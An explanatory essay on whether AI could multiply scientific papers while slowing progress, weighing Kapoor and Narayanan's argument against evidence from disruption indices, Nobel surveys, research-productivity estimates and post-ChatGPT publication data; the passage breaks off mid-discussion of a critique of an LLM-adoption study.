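# The production-progress paradox: whether AI could multiply scientific papers and slow science

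## The essay's claim and the causes it names

The number of scientific papers is growing exponentially, while scientific progress appears to be flat or slowing. In *Could AI slow science?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2025) called this mismatch the production-progress paradox and argued that AI is likely to make it worse. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where Kapoor was then a doctoral candidate. They published the essay on 16 July 2025 in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil and now called AI as Normal Technology.

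They were answering forecasts from leaders of the AI industry, who had promised cures for cancer, a doubled human lifespan, the colonization of space and a century of progress within a decade. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2024 that AI would let biology and medicine cover 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. Behind such forecasts lies a simple inference: AI helps with every step of research, from reading the literature to reviewing the finished paper, so research as a whole must speed up. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that this follows. A tool can help each scientist who adopts it and still do nothing for science as an institution, or harm it. (An early reader objected that they discuss the AI of 2025 while the forecasts concern much stronger systems, an objection that belongs with the case for acceleration.)

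The pair had made much of the argument before. In April 2025 they published a commentary in *Nature* on the risks of AI-based modelling. On 30 June they wrote to the two US Senate offices behind the American Science Acceleration Project, an initiative to speed up American innovation. In that letter, *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), they advised against any further incentives for scientists to adopt AI.

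### What "slow" means

Kapoor and Narayanan use "production" to mean the volume of research output, which they count mainly in papers. Progress is an advance in what science understands or can do, and it has no agreed measure. They illustrate the difference with plate tectonics. Until the middle of the last century, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. Kapoor and Narayanan say that geologists of that time could not even ask the right questions. They could have published on cooling forever without arriving at the idea that continents move.

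Kapoor and Narayanan say the rate of publication rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, which fits the doubling time of about 12 years they give elsewhere. AI companies, funders and policymakers want to push that rate higher. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to widening a highway when a toll booth is holding up the traffic.

"Slow" can refer to two things. A relative slowdown means less progress per paper, per researcher or per dollar. An absolute slowdown means less total progress in a year than before, or less than there would have been without AI. If science advanced as much in 2015 as in 1900 while publishing 500 times as many papers, then progress per paper fell by a factor of 500, though total annual progress need not have fallen in any year.

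Kapoor and Narayanan list five kinds of evidence: citation patterns, new phrases in paper titles, scientists' opinions of Nobel-winning work, the age of that work, and economists' estimates of research productivity. They conclude that the decline relative to inputs "seems very clear", while "it is less clear what is happening at an aggregate level". The economist Matt Clancy, whose review *Science is getting harder* they recommend, makes the same distinction for technology. He considers it ambiguous whether the rate of progress is falling, but says that keeping up the pace certainly seems to take more and more effort. Kapoor and Narayanan are less precise in the essay's opening, where they write that progress "by any available measure, has been constant or even slowing", and in a heading that, without qualification, describes science as slowing.

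Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast about AI is also relative, because they expect the gap between production and progress to worsen. That could happen even if science speeds up. If AI doubled the number of papers and raised yearly progress by a fifth, progress per paper would drop by 40%, but science would still progress faster each year than it would have without AI. To show that AI slows science in the sense most readers will take from the title, they need causes that reduce total progress. Some of the causes they name would do that, and others might not. They also hedge their forecast, saying that the gap is "likely" to worsen, though perhaps not in every field, and that reform could still reverse the trend.

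### Too many papers

One cause they name is overproduction. Scientists can read only so many papers in a year. As more are published, readers fall back on well-known work, as Johan Chu and James Evans reported from citation data, and miss papers that depart from the canon. Career incentives also favour safe work. Universities can count papers and grants today but can recognise progress only years later, so they hire and promote on the counts. Anyone who needs tenure therefore does better with several safe papers than with one long, risky project. Peter Higgs, who won the Nobel Prize in physics, said that modern academia would not have considered him productive enough to employ.

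Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of biomedicine as evidence that scientists avoid risk. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, treated biomedical knowledge as a network of molecules, with a link between any two that appear together in an article, and science as a sequence of experiments that uncovers the network. From millions of articles over 30 years, they worked out which experiments scientists choose and found that most stay close to central, well-known molecules. They then tested thousands of alternative strategies on a supercomputer to find better ones, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). The efficient strategies took more risks as a field aged and explored more distant connections, whereas scientists in practice focus increasingly on the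 central molecules.

In a companion paper that year, most of the same researchers found that scientists were six times more likely to repeat a known link between chemicals than to establish a new one. Papers that established new links drew more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more, and the researchers judged the extra reward too small to offset the risk.

All this is good evidence that caution slows discovery, but weaker evidence that overproduction causes the caution. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the problem is getting worse over time, and Rzhetsky and colleagues found that fields grow more conservative with age. In the companion paper, however, the proportion of repeat work held steady over 25 years, and an effect of a field's age is not an effect of how many papers it publishes. Scientists' caution also has an explanation that would apply even in a small literature.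 *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, a 2024 analysis, traces it to the fact that colleagues can see only a scientist's results, not how hard the scientist worked or how risky the project was. A bold experiment that fails then looks much like idleness, and a community that awards prestige for results will discourage both.

AI bears on this cause by making papers easier to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan expect researchers to chase publication counts more easily and attention to concentrate further on famous work. They also think AI might make individual scientists more creative while making their ideas collectively more alike. They noted in 2025 that some AI researchers already co-authored close to 100 papers a year. A columnist who covers AI writing tools in The Transmitter's *From bench to bot* recognised their own doubts in the argument and highlighted its oddest feature, that AI's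 efficiency gains might themselves slow science.

### Whether the easy discoveries are gone

The main rival explanation is that scientists make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more work through no one's fault. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) illustrates this with an orchard, where pickers strip the lowest branches first and later need a ladder. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, prefers the analogy of foragers who clear the ground around their camp and have to walk farther each day. In both analogies, the workers bring home less per hour even though they are as capable as before.

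Kapoor and Narayanan are not convinced that science is slowing because the easy discoveries have already been made. They rely partly on Adam Mastroianni's essay *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* (2022), which argues that people can still discover things. Mastroianni collected examples of people announcing that a field was nearly complete shortly before a revolution in it, as happened in physics in the 1890s. Kapoor and Narayanan add that scientific tools improve, and that new fields such as computer science, genetics, molecular biology and climate science keep opening, with easy discoveries of their own. They conclude that the hypothesis can at best partly explain slowdowns within fields.

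That concession matters more than it may seem, because a field can have endless discoveries ahead of it and still need more work for each. The physicists of the 1890s were wrong to think that little remained to discover, but we can't infer from their mistake how much work the next discovery would take. New fields also age. In UChicago Medicine's account, Andrey Rzhetsky said that many experiments in a new field have a good chance of revealing a connection, while an established field requires "much more effort, time and resources". One of Kapoor and Narayanan's own five measures, the economists' estimates of research productivity, shows a decline inside particular areas such as semiconductors and agriculture, where the low-hanging fruit hypothesis predicts it.

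Whether science as a whole gets harder therefore depends on how fast new fields open, how fast old ones become difficult, and how many scientists stay in the old ones. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate none of these, so their reply shows only that individual fields could get harder without science getting harder overall. The two explanations are also compatible, because risky experiments would help most in mature fields, where Rzhetsky and colleagues' evidence suggests scientists are least inclined to run them.

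Whether the toll booth analogy fits depends on this dispute. If discoveries have simply become more laborious, a tool that cuts the labour of reading, coding and analysis helps directly, just as adding lanes helps when a highway has too few. If the volume of papers is itself the obstacle, the same tool does harm. But overproduction is the only cause in the essay that depends on the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan present the others as ways AI could hold science back, regardless of what has slowed it so far.

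### Errors that nobody checks

Most uses of AI in research amount to software development, which Kapoor and Narayanan think scientists are notoriously bad at. Automated testing and version control are routine in industry but patchy in research. Peer reviewers do not examine code and often could not. Of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had pledged to share data and code, 93% came with neither. A 2016 study found Excel-related errors in one in five genetics papers, some of them because the program had turned the gene name Septin 2 into the date September 2. Customers report bugs in a company's software, but a bug in the code behind a scientific paper may go unreported for years.

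Machine learning adds a subtler mistake, data leakage. To measure how well a model predicts, a researcher trains it on some of the data and tests it on the rest. If information from the test data reaches the model during training, the score overstates how well the model would do on new cases. Kapoor and Narayanan, in AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, compare this to giving away the answers before an exam. They mention a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leak.

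Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 30 fields and 648 papers. They also reworked some cases themselves, including several political science papers that had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leaks, which nobody could have found just by reading the papers.

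The total of 648 does not give an error rate for science at large, because it comes from a list of 41 papers that all report errors. Twenty of the 41 state both how many papers they examined and how many had errors, and in 11 of those 20, errors affected more than half the papers examined. A single review in law supplies 156 of the 648. Kapoor and Narayanan use figures like these to raise "the possibility" that most AI-enabled research in many fields is flawed, which is as much as the figures support. They add that a leak leaves a paper's claim without enough evidence but does not prove it false. The survey's sources date from 2001 to 2024 and concern conventional predictive models, so it does not measure errors in the code that AI agents write today. In the essay, they say only that they suspect generative AI will bring widespread errors of its own.

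Where such errors do spread, they count toward an absolute slowdown, because scientists who build on a false result lose the time they put into it. We can't tell from the survey how that lost time compares with the time AI saves.

### Prediction without theory

The next cause concerns how scientists use models. The statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of modelling. In one, researchers start from a hypothesis about how the world works and use data to draw inferences about it. In the other, they treat the process being modelled as a black box and judge the model only by how well it predicts. Breiman argued for the second. Kapoor and Narayanan think this focus on prediction suits industry but worry about its effect on science.

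Their analogy, first set out in the *Nature* commentary, is the old Earth-centred astronomy. Whenever a planet strayed from its predicted place, astronomers corrected the predictions by adding an epicycle, a small circle on top of the planet's main path. The Sun-centred model was about equally accurate, and it won because it explained the motions far more simply. They fear that AI may be superb at making corrections like these, and that if it draws good predictions out of a wrong theory, scientists will keep the theory longer. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* raises the same concern about brain research, where Hodgkin and Huxley once described the nerve impulse with four variables and a handful of parameters.

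*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that closely parallels the analogy. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², that force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The model's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The test could be passed, since the same procedure recovered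 Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three general-purpose language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's orbit and ten true force values, with no hint that they were forces, and had to supply the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The trial covered five solar systems and used models that their makers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence now.

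In a follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from compounding. Their transformer then encoded the geometry of ellipses, as Kepler had described orbits. When they also restricted it to the two most recent positions, it encoded Newtonian forces almost exactly. A modest assumption, that the next state depends only on the immediate past, was therefore enough to overcome the failure, which is not a fixed limit of the technology.

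Yet the same experiment supports Kapoor and Narayanan's main point. The ellipse-fitting version predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately than the force-based one, so a researcher choosing on accuracy alone would have picked Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for, and found the forces by probing the network for them. They acknowledge that an autonomous "AI physicist" would need some way to extract an unknown law without that prior knowledge.

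The analogy can also be read another way, because Kepler's ellipses were a predictive pattern without a mechanism, and Newton built on them. Good predictions can give theorists something to explain. They do harm when scientists stop looking for the explanation, and whether that happens depends on what journals and colleagues will accept. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Position*, see a strong conflict between the standards of natural science and machine learning's practice of judging a model by its predictions, but they also identify uses where the practice is harmless or helpful. One is correcting for instrument effects and background signals, which scientists want to remove but don't need to understand.

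The last cause is the loss of human understanding. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the mathematician William Thurston that much of the value of solving a problem lies in what the solver learns. They compare using AI to skip that learning to taking a forklift to the gym. They acknowledge that pure mathematics is the extreme case. In weather forecasting or materials synthesis, the result may be all that anyone wants. Most fields fall somewhere in between.

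### The remedies

Kapoor and Narayanan, who use AI enthusiastically themselves, want institutions to change rather than scientists to give it up. They call for more money for metascience, the empirical study of how science works, which receives a fraction of a percent of science funding. They want this partly because the paradox itself still has, in their words, little "analytical precision".

Incentives are harder to fix because any new measure of merit invites gaming, and true progress shows up too late for a hiring committee to use. The essay does offer one hopeful possibility: if AI makes papers easy enough to produce, counting them may become so plainly useless that universities stop. Credit might then go to work that is hard to automate, such as new theories. *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, sent to the Senate offices, recommends, among other things, funding reproducibility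 studies and deliberately supporting research that current AI methods cannot handle. It argues that more incentives to adopt AI would be "pushing on a string" because researchers who can use it productively already do.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that developers should stop building more literature review tools and instead ask mathematicians, for example, what would help them understand a proof. Developers currently test whether a literature review tool saves time at comparable quality. Kapoor and Narayanan would also test whether its users end up understanding the literature better or worse, and how a field's attention would change if everyone used it. There are no established methods for measuring either effect.

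Kapoor and Narayanan would most like to see tools that find errors, and they grant that AI could help counter the problem they describe. They have built benchmarks that test whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code. Two other projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, used AI in 2025 to look for flaws in published papers. AI could also review scientists' code as they write it. If such tools become reliable and common, they write, AI could save researchers much of the time they now waste on erroneous work, provided that journals and funders begin to reward people for finding mistakes.

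## How progress was measured before AI tools spread

All five lines of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor offer for a slowdown use data from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This evidence can therefore show whether the production-progress paradox already existed, but not how AI has affected it since.

### Disruption scores

The best known of the five is a 2023 *Nature* paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, who scored almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on the CD index. This citation measure runs from -1, for work that consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that disrupts it. The reasoning is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it and stop citing the work it drew on.

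The index sorts works published in the following years, usually five, into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and R the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later works cite only the paper, two cite both the paper and its references, and two cite only its references. The score is then (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4.

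Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average paper became far less disruptive between 1945 and 2010. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, put the drop at around 90%, which left the average close to zero. Yet the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average seems to have fallen largely because the number of other papers grew.

Changes in citation habits could produce some of the same pattern. In the example above, suppose science grows and reference lists lengthen, so that 32 later works instead of two cite only the paper's references. The score drops to 4/40, or 0.1, although the same six works still cite the paper without citing its references. Alexander Petersen and colleagues make this argument in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even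 have risen between 2005 and 2015.

The index also fails to class some obvious breakthroughs as disruptive, including the paper on AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the measure altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

### The missing references

A more specific problem arises when a database lists no references for a paper. The index then can't count any citations to the paper's references, so B and R are both zero and the formula becomes F/F. The paper scores 1, the maximum for disruption, as soon as anyone cites it, even if it is an ordinary paper whose reference list the database has lost.

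In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such entries had produced the decline. They noticed that the 2023 paper's histograms left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, because a bug in the plotting software dropped the largest values without warning. The averages still included these papers and patents. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

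Holst and colleagues then looked up the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had a score of 1 and no recorded references. They found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents cited earlier work. Entries without references were also more common in the early decades, so the team concluded that the falling curve reflected better record-keeping.

They had sent their critique to *Nature* in 2023, and the journal published it with a reply on 12 August 2026. By then its title made the weaker claim that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. In a statement from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, Vincent Ginis still said that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Ginis added that the earlier study gives no reliable basis for saying science is becoming less groundbreaking, though the correction does not show that it is becoming more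 so.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the decline still appears under the critics' own methods. They took SciSciNet, the free database that the critics had used for much of their work, and left out every paper without references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, women's participation in research teams rose by 13.6 points on the same scale. Park, Leahey and Funk also ran the critics' regression, which adjusts for the effect of having no references, on their own original data. The predicted disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 for papers, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

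They also challenged the critics' data. By their count, a fifth of the SciSciNet sample is material that isn't research and wouldn't be expected to cite anything, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Such material fell from 40% of the sample in 1945 to 8% in 2010, which could by itself explain why entries without references became rarer. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand, 48 also appear in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the original study of papers. Web of Science lists the references correctly for 45 of these, and the original study had excluded the other three.

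This last point weakens the critics' explanation more than their arithmetic. The hand check shows that references are missing from SciSciNet, but not that they are missing equally often from Web of Science. Still, the decline also nearly disappears in Web of Science when the papers with perfect scores are removed, so the steep fall depends on those papers, whether or not their scores are errors. Some deserve their perfect scores, including the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement and Dennis Gabor's paper introducing holography, neither of which cites any other work.

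The two sides also judge the remaining decline differently. The critics looked at the curve, where a drop of 0.082 is hard to see on a scale from -1 to 1. Park and colleagues looked at ranks instead, because most papers' scores are so close together that adding 0.082 would move a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. They also equate the drop with the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. But an average of 0.131 for Nobel-winning papers, on a scale that goes up to 1, suggests that the index only weakly distinguishes great work.

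The decline was therefore probably smaller than the original 90%, but its size is uncertain. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the Web of Science licence did not allow Park and colleagues to share all their data. The critics say they have reconstructed the original analysis anyway, but Funk told *The Economist* that they did it improperly. In October 2026, *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) described the dispute as not yet fully resolved and quoted Funk's admission that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

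### The inventory of other studies

Park's business school, INSEAD, answered the critics partly by citing more than 100 independent studies that document a decline. That number probably comes from *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, February 2026), which inventories 105 studies. Calling them all independent overstates their independence, because Park, Leahey and Funk are three of the inventory's five authors and the 105 studies include their own reply to Holst.

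A large majority of the 105 studies report falling disruptiveness. Many draw on the same few citation databases, so errors in those databases would carry over across studies. The more useful studies don't rely on citations. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others measured similarity between car models or between Japanese woodblock prints and also found declines, but they provide little evidence about science.

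Wu and colleagues also list exceptions, including fetal surgery, AI research after 2014 and patents after 2008. They found the studies mainly by collecting works that cite four well-known papers on disruption, two of which Funk co-wrote. They acknowledge that this could miss relevant work.

A study of 41 million papers found that the share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers held steady. Missing references could also distort that count, but if it is accurate, it suggests that the slowdown is relative rather than absolute, with a constant amount of unusual work in a much larger literature.

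### New phrases in titles

The second line of evidence comes from article titles rather than citations. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted the concepts in about 20 million titles from physics, astronomy and biomedicine. A computer split each title into phrases at punctuation marks and common words, and kept at most the last three words of each phrase. It then counted the different phrases in samples of 10,000 phrases. Without a fixed sample size, a larger literature would look more varied simply because it was larger.

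Over the long run, all three fields became a few times broader, while the number of papers grew a hundredfold or more. Breadth did not always change with output. Physics output fell fivefold during the Second World War with no loss of breadth, and breadth grew fastest in the 1970s, when output was flat.

The stagnation that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to Milojević appears in a 2022 update covering all of science, which Matt Clancy reproduces in *Science is getting harder*. In that update, growth gradually slows after the 1970s, stops, and turns into a slight decline. The 2015 paper does not show this stagnation, although growth in physics had slowed by then.

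Such a plateau means that 10,000 phrases from recent titles are no more varied than 10,000 from some years earlier. Science could still have been covering more topics in total, since far more than 10,000 phrases now appear each year. Another study that Clancy cites suggests that it was, because the number of different keywords that authors gave their papers kept growing between 1999 and 2013, though more slowly than the number of papers.

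The method also ignores the importance of ideas. Milojević notes that "mass-energy equivalence" counts as one new phrase, as would the name of any minor technique. In the American physics journals she analysed, breadth barely changed in the first decades of the twentieth century, when physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics. She attributes this to most of the founders publishing in Europe. Team size may also affect the measure, because papers by more than 100 physicists have only 35% of the breadth of small-team papers for the same number of phrases. A shift towards big collaborations could therefore reduce the measured breadth without any shortage of ideas.

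### What the Nobel prizes show

Two of the five measures use Nobel prizes, which go to discoveries whose importance few people dispute. In 2018 Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might have to choose between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. Collison and Nielsen then calculated how often each decade's discoveries beat those of other decades.

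Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the result as rough equality between the 1910s and the 1980s in physics, chemistry and medicine, which leaves out differences between the fields. As Clancy describes the data, physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s and rated later work broadly lower. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated higher than those from the first, with no clear trend within the second half.

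Even the flat stretches are a little surprising, because the number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980. If the committee had more discoveries to choose from, the winners should have become more impressive. They didn't, which suggests less progress per scientist. But each field gets at most one prize a year, so the survey compares only the very best work and can't show whether there was more good work below it. A field that made three Nobel-quality discoveries a year would look the same as a field that made one.

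Clancy's own measure is the age of the prize-winning work. Until about 1970, about 90% of the papers behind each year's prizes had appeared in the preceding 20 years. By 2015, the ten-year average was closer to 50%. Santo Fortunato also found in 2014 that the wait between discovery and prize had grown, and that it grew faster after the 1960s.

This could mean that recent discoveries are less impressive, but it could also mean that progress has sped up. Suppose physicists make one prizeworthy discovery a year and the committee honours one a year, so nobody has to wait. If physicists start making two a year, the backlog grows by one every year, and a committee that wants to honour people before they die will spend more of its prizes on old work. Faster progress would then lower Clancy's percentage, just as slower progress would.

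Clancy doubts that the committee works this way, because half the awards still go to recent work. The 2020 chemistry prize, for example, went to the gene-editing method CRISPR less than a decade after the main discoveries. That rules out a strict queue, but the committee could make exceptions for CRISPR and still have a growing backlog. The percentage alone doesn't show whether there are too few recent discoveries or too many.

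### Research productivity

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb took a different approach in their 2020 paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". They began with an identity:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to Huxiu's *科学"大减速* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, keeping it going now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the rate of doubling is steady, each researcher contributes about one eighteenth as much. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields and in medicine, where they measured progress by life expectancy.

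This is the clearest evidence of a relative slowdown, because it measures an outcome people want and does not rely on citations. It does not show an absolute slowdown, since chips kept improving at the same rate.

One objection is that the result depends on measuring growth in percentages, which treat a step from a thousand transistors to two thousand the same as a step from a billion to two billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity soared. Economists usually use percentages because they care about how fast living standards compound, but the same data can be analyzed either way.

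The other limit is that Bloom and colleagues measured technology rather than science. Chip density can stall because of engineering problems or cost while physics advances, and a scientific advance such as plate tectonics may add nothing to crop yields for decades.

### Whether volume itself hinders new ideas

None of these measures shows why progress per paper fell. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides the main evidence for the claim that too many papers are themselves an obstacle to progress. It analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Chu and Evans propose that too many papers overload readers and that new ideas get in one another's way. They compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, one grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides interfere with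 one another and none spreads far.

Citation patterns are consistent with this. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the rankings of its 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the ranking is more stable. In the largest fields, papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer citations each year, while the most-cited papers show no decline on average. The share of papers with a disruption score above zero falls from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

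That last result avoids part of the citation-inflation problem. Later works that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself can move its score towards zero, but they can't change whether it is positive or negative. Longer reference lists can still change the sign, because they make a later work more likely to share at least one reference with the paper it cites.

Other figures in the same study point away from an absolute slowdown. The share of papers in the top 5% for disruption falls from 8.8% in a field of 1,000 papers a year to 3.6% at 10,000 and 0.6% at 100,000. Those shares work out to 88, 360 and 600 papers a year, so larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers.

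The design can't establish cause, because Chu and Evans observed fields as they grew, and fields also get older as they grow. Researchers in a young field may try many directions and settle on a productive canon, which then attracts more researchers. The canon's success would then explain both the field's growth and the continued citation of old papers. Chu and Evans say in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out directly.

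They did narrow the possible explanations. With the calendar year held constant, a tenfold increase in papers still raised the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a paper from the top 0.1% when the field was ten times larger, so the change does not come only from newcomers with different habits. A convincing test would need an event that changed only the number of papers in a field, and their data contain none.

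### Relative, absolute or neither

Most of the measures support a relative slowdown, and they do so for different reasons.

| Measure | Kind of slowdown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CD index | Relative, of disputed size | The average falls while the number of highly disruptive works stays roughly flat |
| Phrases in titles | Relative | The count is per 10,000 phrases, so total variety can still grow |
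| Survey on Nobel-winning work | Relative; possibly absolute at the top of physics | Each prize has far more scientists behind it, and physicists rate later winners lower |
| Age of Nobel-winning work | Neither on its own | A shortage of new discoveries and a surplus would both lengthen the wait |
| Research productivity | Relative | More researchers sustain a similar rate of growth |
| Chu and Evans's large fields | Relative | The disruptive share shrinks faster than the number of disruptive papers grows |

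The physics survey comes closest to showing an absolute slowdown, but it covers only one field and ends with the discoveries of the 1980s. Its high point is the decades when physicists created quantum mechanics, which would be hard for almost any later period to match. Bloom and colleagues' method could also reveal an absolute slowdown wherever growth declined, but Clancy leaves open whether growth has declined for technology as a whole.

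## What publication records and surveys show since AI tools spread

The clearest change since AI tools spread is in the number of papers. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, the papers that researchers post publicly before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions took eight years to double and then about two years to double again, so yearly growth rose from roughly 10% to 40%.

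The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, so arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month from 1 October. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions that month. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and one month is too little to tell whether the cap slowed growth. The cap is also easy to get round because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

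### How much of the growth is AI

arXiv attributes the surge partly to AI. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), it described an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope", in studies sliced into several articles, and in dense AI-written papers. But nobody can tell from the totals how many of the extra papers AI wrote, how many it merely helped along, and how many would have appeared anyway. The totals also include papers that moderators go on to reject.

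Some of the growth may be worthwhile research. Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's cap for this reason, arguing that a scientist with AI tools and an automated lab can now get from a question to a result in days. On this view, the cap makes the speed at which science enters the record depend on how much free time arXiv's moderators have.

Growth also differs greatly between fields. Submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi. *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, a blog post by an economist who writes as paulgp, compares yearly growth in the number of papers posted in three other arXiv categories between 2022–2024 and 2024–2026. The yearly rate rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics, and stayed at 18% in machine learning.

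Counting errors can exaggerate the growth in papers. Early in 2026, Woit (2026), in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, reported that the number of new papers in theoretical high-energy physics seemed to have almost doubled within a year. He corrected this after a reader noticed that the search had sorted papers by the date of their latest revision. That method always inflates the counts for recent months, because authors revise new papers soon after posting them. By original submission date, January's total had grown from 544 to 617, or about 13%.

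### Whether scientists who use LLMs write more

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, tried to link extra papers to the people who use AI, which can't be done from submission totals. They used 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for the social sciences). They focused on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

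The researchers couldn't observe who used an LLM, so they inferred it from abstracts. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, then compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. For each later abstract, they estimated how much of the text looked AI-modified, and counted the paper as LLM-assisted if the share was more than a tenth. They treated an author as an adopter from the month of their first such paper. Then they compared the change in adopters' output with the change in similar non-adopters' output.

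After adopting LLMs, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, relative to non-adopters. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who posted 89% more papers on bioRxiv. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted between 24% and 46% more. The difference is probably because LLMs make it easier to write in a second language. If so, some of the extra papers report research that scientists could already do but were slow to write up.

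### The quiet month before adoption

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) objected in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption would produce an apparent gain even if LLMs had no effect.

If the detector independently flags each paper with probability p, a month in which an author submits n papers has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one flagged paper. With p at 0.3, that chance is 30% for one paper and 66% for three, so an author's first flag tends to fall in a busy month. Kusumegi and colleagues left the adoption month, marked by the first flag, out of their published graph. When Renault and colleagues put it back, the graph showed a jump in output that month.

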